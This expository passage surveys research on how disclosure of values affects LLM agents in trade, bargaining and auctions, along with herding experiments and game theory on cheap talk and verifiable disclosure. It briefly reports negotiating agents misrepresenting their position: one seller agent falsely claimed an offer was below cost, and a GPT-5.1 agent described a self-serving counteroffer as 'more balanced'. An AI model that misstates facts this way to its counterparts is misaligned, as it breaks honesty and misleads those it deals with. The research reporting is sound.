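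Models also differ in how strongly they follow one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In all 13 models, seeing these counts shifted recommendations away from what agents chose independently. When the titles were in random order, the shift was 2.4 times as large in models that don't reason before answering as in reasoning models. The ratio rose to 3.2 when popular songs were also listed first.

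Early choices had lasting effects. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, even when the titles were in random order. Herding was weaker in models that scored higher on a general capability test. The small model in Ilami and Heydari's experiment may therefore show more coupling than a stronger one would. But Hashemi and colleagues did not test that model or measure payoffs.

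How agents learn about their peers may matter too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that herding in an earlier experiment shrank, and sometimes vanished, when agents had to learn their peers' views from a discussion instead of a tally. It suggests that a tally lets advanced models recognise a classic conformity experiment and give the expected response. Ilami and Heydari's prompts also list peers' actions, so the same objection could apply to them. The objection is weaker for agents that will read an explicit list in practice, such as a feed of other agents' bids.

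*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on crowding. Eighteen GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds. They saw either only their own past choices, or those choices and how many agents had taken each route. With two identical routes, agents that saw only their own choices switched less often. An even split is both the best outcome and the equilibrium in that case, with a cost of 300 per agent.

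Goodyear and colleagues then added a bridge that creates Braess's paradox. In equilibrium, all 18 agents take the bridge and each has a travel cost of 360. When agents read a summary of past rounds with their payoffs, an average of 15.9 took the bridge if they saw only their own choices, compared with 10.9 if they saw everyone's. Ignoring variation between rounds, those averages imply travel costs of about 343 and 315 per trip. Agents who saw only their own choices were therefore closer to the equilibrium, which in this game is worse for all of them.

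The format of the history often mattered more than whose choices it included. Agents that read a short summary of past rounds generally played closer to equilibrium than agents that read the full transcript. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025) studies a game in which joining brings a higher reward when others join. It likewise finds that agents' expectations of their peers depend on how the prompt arranges the same kind of past results.

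More capable models may not solve the crowding problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. All the agents saw recent attendance, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of hiding it. Larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. In the two set-ups for which the paper gives figures, agents choosing at random, with probabilities matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloading to similar reasoning about the same record, which can lead agents to make the same choice even if none is trying to copy another.

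## Revealing agents' values in trade, bargaining and auctions

An agent can use a record of its counterparts' past actions to guess what they want, or a market operator can disclose how much they value the goods. The agent can then look for a deal that suits both sides better, which Erdogan and colleagues call *value discovery*. It can also work out how much more it can demand before the other side walks away, and they call demanding this larger share *value capture*.

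In the haggling example where the buyer's ceiling was either $1,000 or $500, telling the seller's agent the ceiling allowed sales that would otherwise have failed, and it also let the seller take the whole gain.

### Why private values block some trades

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each agent knows only its own figure. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

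A seller has a reason to ask for more than its cost, and a buyer has a reason to offer less than the item is worth to it. In the equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + 25, and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 8⅓. A seller with a cost of $30 therefore asks for $45 and a buyer with a value of $50 offers $41.67, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created a gain of $20.

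Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. Only 56% of the pairs that could gain by trading meet this condition. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the agents still get 84% of the possible gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no other procedure would create larger average gains in this example. They also prove that when the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, no procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part expecting to lose.

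This result covers every procedure, including open-ended conversation, because any equilibrium has an equivalent in which both agents honestly report their values to a broker, who then applies a fixed rule. The rule must make honesty at least as profitable as lying. For every worthwhile trade to happen in the $0 to $100 example, the rule must give each side, on average, the entire gain from trading. That gain averages $16.67 per meeting, so an outsider would have to add another $16.67.

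Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the assumptions. If the seller's cost can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's value can only be $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. Another assumption is *quasi-linear utility*, which means that an agent's utility is its money plus the value of the goods it holds. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade can be possible without this assumption, but an AI agent instructed to maximise its monetary payoff fits it well.

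Language-model agents do misstate their values. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues report, an item cost the seller $22.40 and was worth $26.60 to the buyer, and each agent knew only its own figure. When the buyer offered $25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although its private notes show it had calculated a profit of $2.60. It then refused a final offer of $26, so there was no sale. The refusal was a mistake, since no better offer could follow. The theorem holds because of behaviour like the seller's earlier bluff.

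Disclosing both values would have exposed the bluff, but the agents would still have had to work out how to divide the $4.20, and agents that disagree about the division can fail to trade.

### What people did with the same information

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets by typing messages at separate computer terminals. A player with 60 tickets had a 60% chance of winning a personal prize. If the pair failed to agree, neither player won anything. In one version, player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75.

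John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts an even split of the tickets in this game. The prediction depends only on how each player ranks the possible outcomes for itself, and both players want as many tickets as they can get. Neither the size of the other player's prize nor knowledge of it should affect the split.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that players divided the tickets differently when they knew both prizes. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost evenly. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, player 1 received about 35 more tickets than player 2 on average. A difference of 50 would have given both players the same expected winnings.

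Knowing both prizes made the players' expected winnings more equal but smaller in total. If every pair handed out all its tickets, a pair's combined expected winnings fell from about $2.53 to $2.07, because more tickets went to the player with the smaller prize.

In 1982, Roth and Malouf repeated the test with chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 3 cents each to the other. Players tended to equalise whatever both of them could see. Those who knew both values again moved towards equal money, while those who knew only their own value mostly split the chips evenly, even in a version where Nash's theory predicted a very uneven split.

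*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) reports a further experiment to separate the effects of giving particular facts to particular bargainers. It showed that both who receives the information and how much there is matter.

An AI agent may not share this preference for equal shares, and its instructions can rule it out. In the bargaining experiment below, each agent's prompt stated that agreement, equality and fairness earned no extra reward.

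### Three settings and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5; and xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main runs, separate copies of one model played every role in a market, each instructed to maximise its own gain. Only the disclosed facts changed between conditions.

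At the lowest level of disclosure, an agent knows just its own values or cost. The table shows what the two higher levels add.

| Setting | What the agents do | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Two agents swap units of two resources, in up to eight messages | Which resource the other agent values more | The other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining | A seller and a buyer agree on a price for one item, in up to two, four or six messages | Whether some price would benefit both | The exact cost and value |
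| Auction | Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, all at the same time | The order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs | All the exact values and costs |

*Realised performance*, W, scores the final outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for the best possible result. In trade and auctions, W is the total gain as a share of the maximum. In bargaining, every sale creates the same total gain, so W measures how evenly the price p divides it between a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v:

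W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. This score does not measure welfare, because two agents that always agree on lopsided prices create the largest possible total gain but score close to 0.

*Candidate quality*, Q, uses the same scale to score the best offer by either agent that would have left neither worse off, whether or not the other agent accepted it. In auctions, Q is the share of the maximum gain that would result if trade took place between every profitable pair formed by the ranked prices. The *realisation gap*, L = Q − W, is the part of the possible gain that the agents identified but did not turn into a deal.

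### A trade that exact values made worse

In a sample market with two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, agent A has two units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and two of Y. Each prefers the resource that the other has more of. The table shows the exchange they made at each level of disclosure. To illustrate the gains, suppose A values each unit of X at 30 and each unit of Y at 70, while B values X at 80 and Y at 20. These values come from the set used in the experiment and reproduce the reported percentages.

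| What the agents knew | Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own values only | One X for one Y | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Coarse disclosure | Two X for two Y | 80 | 120 | 100% |
| Full disclosure | One X for two Y | 110 | 40 | 75% |

Once A knows that B prefers X, it can tell that any equal swap helps both of them and that a larger equal swap helps more. It still can't tell whether B would give two Y for one X. If B valued X at 60 and Y at 40, B would lose 20 from that trade. When A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 40, so A can ask for that trade and expect B to accept. A gains 30 more than under coarse disclosure, and B gains 80 less.

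Across the 90 trade markets, the effect depended on the model. The table gives average realised gains as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already came close to the best trade when they knew only the rankings, so they had little left to learn from exact values about where the gains were, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more to learn.

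Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer *extractive* if, compared with the previous offer, it increases the proposer's gain but reduces both the other agent's gain and the total gain. In markets where agent B had the better opportunity to make extractive counteroffers, their average number per negotiation rose under full disclosure from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. For GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain, while agent A's fell by 22.5.

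Extractive counteroffers did not always reduce the agents' combined gains. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full disclosure, but its agents had larger combined gains. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both sides gained on average.

Knowing exact values can also help an agent defend itself. In one trade with full disclosure, a GPT-5.1 agent described its counteroffer as more balanced, although it raised the agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent had the figures to check this claim and objected, and the two settled on a more even deal.

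### More agreement on less even terms

In the bargaining experiment, the last message can only accept or refuse an offer. The message limits are all even, so the agent that starts also makes the last possible offer. If both agents know the cost and the value, equilibrium theory predicts that the starter gets almost the entire gain, whatever the limit. The other agent should accept a last offer that leaves it a cent better off, and the starter knows this, so the starter has no reason to settle for less earlier.

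With a limit of two messages, GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction. When its sellers made the only offer, their average share of the gain in completed sales rose from 68.8% under coarse disclosure to 97.3% under full disclosure. When its buyers made the only offer, the sellers' share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%.

With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A price that gives one side about 94% of the gain would score 0.24. W, which counts failed negotiations as zero, fell from about 0.59 to 0.22. Full disclosure would still suit an operator that wanted as many sales as possible here, but not one that wanted neither side to do badly.

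With most models, longer talks helped the agent that goes second, although under the equilibrium argument they shouldn't. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's agreements scored an average of 0.06 with a limit of two messages and 0.83 with a limit of six. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.24 to 0.92. These models moved away from equilibrium and towards the even splits that people often choose.

Grok 4.7 stayed much closer to the theory. At six messages, its sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. Its agents did propose fair prices during the bargaining. With full disclosure, its Q rose from 0.79 to 0.97, but its W fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

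GPT-5.1 often made its highest demand in the final offer. With six messages and full disclosure, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, and in 13 of those the proposer asked for more than it had before. Under coarse disclosure, only five negotiations reached that point, and the proposer raised its demand in two of them.

Overall, full disclosure improved W at six messages for seven of the ten models. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

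To benefit from information, an agent also needs a chance to use it. Erdogan and colleagues ran a version in which only the seller received the exact figures. When the seller sent the first of two messages, sellers earned more than under coarse disclosure with all ten models. When the buyer went first, sellers earned the same or less with nine of the ten. A seller that goes second can only accept or refuse the buyer's price, so it gains nothing from knowing how much more the buyer would have paid.

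### When bids and asks miss each other

The auction ranks the buyers' bids from highest to lowest and the sellers' asking prices from lowest to highest, then pairs them off in that order. Each pair trades at the midpoint between its bid and asking price, until trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

The following example uses invented prices. All three pairs could gain by trading, for a maximum total gain of 80 + 55 + 35 = 170.

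| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid and ask, cautious | Bid and ask, ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 70 and 30 | 45 and 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 20 | 60 and 35 | 42 and 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 | 50 and 40 | 40 and 55 |

With the cautious prices, all three pairs trade and the agents gain the full 170. With the ambitious prices, the second buyer offers 8 less than the second seller asks, so only the first pair trades and the total gain is 80. The auction still matches the right buyers with the right sellers, so Q stays at 100%, but W falls to 47%.

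The experiment produced the same pattern. Q was above 99% for every model under both coarse and full disclosure. But moving from coarse to full disclosure reduced realised gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two points, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

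Equilibrium theory helps explain why. In the example, any single price from 25 to 60 would let all three pairs trade, and everyone naming the same price in that range is an equilibrium. A buyer that bids less than the common price drops to the bottom of the ranking and loses its trade, as does a seller that asks for more. Agents that know the exact values can work out this range, but not which price the others will pick. Sellers prefer 60 and buyers prefer 25, and all of them name their prices only once, at the same time.

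If this explanation is right, full disclosure should do the most harm when the range is wide, which is what Erdogan and colleagues found. In markets where every worthwhile trade offered a large gain, full disclosure lowered the total for nine models and left Claude Sonnet 5 unchanged. In markets where the least valuable worthwhile trade offered only a small gain, several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed more trades with exact values, perhaps because the figures left little to disagree about.

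In another test, one side of the auction had the exact figures, and everyone knew this. The informed side took a larger share of the gains than it did under coarse disclosure in all four models tested. Its earnings didn't always rise, because the total gains could shrink.

### When exact values help

Rankings are nearly enough to find the best swap when there are two resources, but not when there are ten. With ten, an agent has to decide which resources to include and in what quantities, and some transfers lower the total gain. If each side hands over everything it has in abundance, the trade achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum. In the ten-resource markets, exact values improved the best offer for all ten models and the final result for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's final result was almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's realised gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Adding resources also changed the opportunities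 for extraction, so the harder search may not fully explain the better results.

Exact figures also help when the range of acceptable prices is narrow. In one bargaining run, the item cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Both Claude Sonnet 5 agents knew that a mutually profitable price existed. But the seller opened at $70, and the buyer eventually accepted $55, at which it would have lost $13.60. The experiment's safeguards blocked the sale. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 8 of 90 negotiations when agents knew only their own figures, in 5 of 90 under coarse disclosure and never under full disclosure. In most of these cases, it wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse.

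Conversation can partly replace disclosure. In six trade markets, raising the message limit from two to twelve increased GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew both sides' values. Eight of the ten models benefited more from longer conversations when they started with less information.

These tests pair copies of one model, which may reason alike. Real counterparts often won't, so Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in all six combinations. The next table shows how many percentage points W changed when disclosure went from coarse to full.

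| Setting | Markets | Change in W across the six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | All three groups | −9.6 to +23.8 |
| Bargaining | Small gain to divide | +7.7 to +77.7 |
| Bargaining | Large gain to divide | −28.4 to +8.8 |
| Auction | All | −14.6 to −4.9 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 each benefited from full disclosure when trading with copies of themselves, and they also benefited when trading with each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained from full disclosure in auctions against copies of itself, but every mixed auction that included it went worse under full disclosure. Testing a model only against copies of itself therefore doesn't reliably show which disclosure policy will suit a market where it meets other models.

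An operator can also give the values to a mediator. This was tested with four models in 30 of the two-resource markets. A third copy of each model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade that each agent could privately accept or refuse. When the mediator had exact values, its proposals came close to the maximum total gain. When the models negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values.

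Mediation was worse than direct negotiation when information was limited, because negotiators could learn from each other as they talked, while the mediator had only the information it was given. The two procedures also had different goals and instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving the information to a mediator.

The experiment gave the mediator the agents' true values, which is a large advantage. In practice, a mediator might have to ask the agents, and an agent that expects its answer to affect the terms has a reason to misstate its value. That brings back the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. The mediator's result is more useful to an operator that already holds reliable records of its users' values.

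### From constructed markets to real goods

Erdogan and colleagues designed their markets to elicit particular behaviour. In bargaining, a profitable price always existed, and two-thirds of the trade markets gave one agent more opportunity to extract value. The averages therefore can't show how often disclosure would help or hurt in an ordinary market.

The confidence intervals cover variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market. Each condition had 30 negotiations, so GPT-5.1's rise in agreement from 70% to 93.3% is an increase from 21 sales to 28. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and the trade prompt told agents to prefer a better counteroffer to a merely profitable one when they thought it likely to succeed. Agents might bargain less hard under other settings or instructions.

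All the agents also knew exactly what each good was worth to the side they represented, which agents acting for real people may not know. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market described earlier, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes. The agents then bargained without consulting them, and one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

Project Deal's agents learnt about other people's prices only from what other agents posted or said, which is closest to the lowest level of disclosure. Some agents revealed more than they needed to. One buyer's agent announced that it could pay up to $100 for a bicycle, though it still bargained a seller down from about $75 to $65.

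Anthropic varied the agents' models but not what the agents knew about one another. It ran four parallel versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once the analysis adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

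Most participants didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the set of deals Haiku made for them.

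## When agents gain by revealing or withholding what they know

Whether an agent gains by revealing something depends on whether the listener can verify it and what the listener will do with it. In Project Deal, a buyer's agent announced that it could pay $100 for a bicycle. It could have kept this to itself, and the seller's agent could not verify the claim.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and the listener can't verify it. Suppose a project's agent knows what share θ of a server its next job needs, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A scheduling agent decides how much to grant and wants to grant exactly θ. The project's agent wants θ + 0.1, so its bias is 0.1. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between the grant and the share it wants.

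If the scheduler believed exact reports, the project's agent would always ask for 0.1 too much. If the scheduler subtracted 0.1 from every report, the agent would add 0.2. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, but vague ones can. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original existence proof, but the theorem stands.

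Suppose the agent says "small" when θ is below a cutoff x and "large" when it is above. The scheduler then grants the middle of the interval, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. An agent exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share it wants must lie halfway between the two grants:

x + 0.1 = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + ¼.

This gives x = 0.3 and grants of 0.15 and 0.65. An agent that needs 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "small".

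With a bias of 0.1, the agent can't convey anything finer than two intervals. In *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) shows that, for any number of intervals, each must be longer than the one before by four times the bias. Three intervals would therefore have lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the full range of 1. Three become possible only if the bias is below 1/12.

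Both agents lose from the lack of trust. The scheduler's expected loss is 0.083 with no message and 0.031 with two. The project's agent loses 0.01 more than the scheduler in each case, so its loss with two messages is 0.041. If it could commit to exact reports, its loss would fall to 0.01 and the scheduler's to zero. The scheduler could also let the agent choose its own share. The agent would then take 0.1 too much every time, but the scheduler would lose only 0.01, which is less than the 0.031 it loses by deciding for itself on vague advice.

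There is always another equilibrium, in which the scheduler ignores every message and the agent has no reason to send informative ones. Wolitzky describes a test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel that rules it out here. An equilibrium fails the test if an agent in the lowest state would prove its state if it could. In this case, an agent that needs nothing wants 0.1. It would rather prove that it needs nothing and get 0 than get 0.5 from a scheduler that ignores it, so the uninformative equilibrium fails. When two messages carry meaning, the same agent gets 0.15 and has no reason to prove its state.

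An agent can credibly say which of two options is better even when it can't credibly say how good either one is. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer can take one of the goods or an outside option, and each of the three is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer. The seller knows the values of both goods, but only the buyer knows the value of the outside option. The buyer would ignore a claim that both goods are excellent. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, and if it tells the truth, the buyer expects the better one to be worth ⅔ instead of ½. This raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔, and the buyer gains too.

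That honesty is fragile because it depends on the seller not caring which good it sells. Wolitzky warns that a small private preference for one sale over the other might determine what the seller says. Good cheap-talk equilibria can also be hard to find in larger problems. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that even approximating the best one for the sender, or for welfare, is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists expect no fast method that always works. But the paper gives efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the number of states is fixed or the receiver has only two actions.

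### Speaking to two audiences at once

An agent's message may reach more than one listener, for instance on a shared message board. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second listener can make an agent either more or less honest.

Suppose a company's agent knows whether demand for its product is high or low. If an investor believes demand is high, the company gains 3 if demand is in fact high and 1 if it is low. If a supplier believes demand is high, it raises its prices and the company loses 2. In private, the agent would always tell the investor that demand is high and the supplier that it is low, so neither would believe it. In public, the agent has to tell both the same thing. If it claims demand is high, the company gains a net 1 when that is true and loses a net 1 when it is false, so the agent tells the truth and both listeners can believe it.

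Adding a listener can also make an honest agent lie, if the agent gains by misleading the new listener. Suppose the agent gains 1 by telling a business partner the truth, whatever the state, and gains 2 whenever a lender believes that demand is high. In public, it would claim high demand even when demand was low. The partner, who would have learnt the truth in private, now learns nothing. However, if an agent would be honest with each listener separately, it can also be honest with both together, because it would lose something with each of them by lying.

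### Facts that an agent can prove

Some messages come with evidence, such as a signed test result or a verified bank balance. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with starting the study of agents that can withhold such facts but can't lie about them. Under fairly broad conditions, these agents reveal everything.

Suppose a used machine is worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 with equal probability. The seller's agent knows the value and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they expect the machine to be worth.

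1. If no seller disclosed, every machine would sell for $300. Sellers with $400 and $500 machines would do better by proving their value.
2. Buyers work this out, so they expect an undisclosed machine to be worth $100, $200 or $300, and offer $200. The seller with a $300 machine now discloses.
3. The offer for the remaining machines falls to $150, so the seller with a $200 machine discloses.
4. Only $100 machines are left, and buyers offer $100 for any machine whose seller stays silent.

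Economists call this process *unravelling*. Buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, and in equilibrium they are right. Sellers therefore disclose without buyers demanding the evidence or a rule requiring it. But as a group they gain nothing here, since the average price is $300 whether they all disclose or none can.

Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers aren't sure, sellers with unfavorable evidence can withhold it, because a silent seller may have nothing to show. If only half of all sellers can prove what their machines are worth, buyers in equilibrium offer about $257 for a machine whose value isn't disclosed. Sellers with evidence of $300 or more disclose it, while those with evidence of $100 or $200 stay silent. Even if 90% of sellers have evidence, a seller with a $100 machine can stay silent and get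 about $171. The same uncertainty protected the weak defender in the earlier attack example.

Disclosure costs can also stop the process. If proof costs $60, a seller with a $200 machine would keep only $140 by disclosing. The seller can earn more by staying silent, as sellers of $100 machines do, and selling for $150.

An operator can therefore influence what AI agents disclose without giving anyone a new fact. If it announces that every agent has received a verified record of its own past performance, an agent that doesn't share its record looks suspicious. Poor performers can conceal their results when agents can plausibly claim to have no record.

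### When evidence also exposes a weakness

An agent may withhold good news because proving it would also reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the brink of war, an example adapted from Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1 in total, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 is strong with probability 0.25 and would then win 60% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 20% of the time. A strong country 2 therefore refuses any share below 0.5, while a weak one accepts 0.1. Country 1 earns 0.75 on average if it offers 0.1, but only 0.5 if it offers enough to satisfy a strong opponent. It therefore offers 0.1, and the two countries fight whenever country 2 is strong.

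A strong country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, and country 1 would then offer 0.5. But the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is country 2's weak point. Country 1 won't attack without knowing the site, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows the site, it attacks, and country 2 loses, say, 0.2. Admitting inspectors would leave a strong country 2 with 0.3, less than the 0.5 it expects from war, so it keeps them out and fights.

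Agents that represent companies face similar problems. An agent that opens its files to prove it has a strong legal case may expose a trade secret, and one that shows its source code to prove it is trustworthy may also reveal the highest price it will pay.

### Sharing demand information with a rival

Competing firms often know different things about demand and could pool what they know, perhaps through a trade association. In the 1980s, Xavier Vives and Esther Gal-Or studied whether firms would choose to do so. They assumed that each firm decides whether to share before it sees its own data, and that any firm that shares is truthful. For firms selling substitute products, the choice depends on whether they compete by setting quantities or prices.

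In the earlier example, two sellers' agents each decided how many units to bring to a market, and the price was 12 minus the total they brought. Suppose the 12 is now a number A that is equally likely to be 15 or 9, and only seller 1 learns which. In a second version, the agents instead set prices for similar products, and each sells A minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The table shows average profits.

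| What the agents choose | Seller 1, not sharing | Seller 1, sharing | Seller 2, not told | Seller 2, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 18.25 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Prices | 33.1 | 34 | 32 | 34 |

When the sellers choose quantities, seller 2 brings 4 units if it doesn't know demand. If it learns that demand is high, it brings 5, which lowers the price when seller 1 has the most to sell. If it learns that demand is low, it brings 3, which raises the price when seller 1 has few units to sell. Seller 1 would lose more in the first case than it would gain in the second, so it withholds what it knows.

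When the sellers compete on price, seller 2 charges 4 if it doesn't know demand. If it learns that demand is high, it raises its price to 5, which sends more customers to seller 1 when sales are most profitable. If it learns that demand is low, it cuts its price to 3, but seller 1 then has less business to lose. Both sellers gain, so seller 1 shares what it knows about demand.

The difference arises because quantities here are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements. Good news about demand makes a quantity-setting rival more aggressive and a price-setting rival less so. The kind of news also matters, since a quantity-setting seller gains by committing to share news about its own costs. A rival that learns those costs are low will bring fewer units to market.

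Withholding also requires commitment. Suppose seller 1 in the quantity game can decide whether to disclose after seeing demand, and can prove what it saw. When demand is low, it discloses, because it earns 9 by doing so and only 6.25 by staying silent. Seller 2 then takes silence to mean that demand is high and brings 5 units. Seller 1's average profit falls to 17, the same as if it always shared. To keep demand secret, an agent therefore needs a rule against disclosing even when disclosure would help it, and its rival has to know about the rule.

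### Disclosing only to an agent that discloses back

Both countries in the war example would gain if country 2 could prove its strength without country 1 using the weak point against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make such deals without a mediator. Each agent submits a *commitment device*, a binding rule that reads the other agents' devices and then determines which agents will learn that agent's private information and what action that agent will take.

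In the war example, country 2's device could admit inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 not to attack the weak point and to give a strong opponent a share of 0.6. A strong country 2 would get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. A weak country 2 would still get 0.1. It couldn't get the larger share by pretending to be strong, because the inspectors would find out.

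In the general construction, each agent's device reveals all of that agent's private information to every agent that submitted the expected device, and nothing to any other agent. If all the devices are as expected, the agents carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others still share their information with each other and use what they know to punish that agent. They withhold their information from it because it might otherwise be able to escape the punishment.

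DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result that describes all the payoffs an equilibrium can support. In their result, an equilibrium can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect, given its private information, if the others punished it. These combinations always include efficient ones, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

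The theorem avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result because agents no longer need an incentive to report honestly. In the earlier example, a seller with a cost of $30 and a buyer with a value of $50 missed a worthwhile sale. With conditional devices, each could reveal its figure only to a device that reveals the other figure and accepts the price halfway between them, so they would trade at $40. Neither could use the other's figure to push for a better price, because both would already have committed to the pricing rule.

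But the theorem also covers many inefficient outcomes, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium agents will reach. If a buyer's device is set to accept no less than three-quarters of the gain and a seller's device no less than half, they will not make a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents also need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about which plans they accept.

A device that cooperates only with an exact match might also fail to cooperate with one that behaves identically but differs by a line of code. An alternative is a program that simulates the other agents' programs and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A shared random signal determines when they do this, and the chain of simulations eventually stops. This leaves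 the programs slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.01, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

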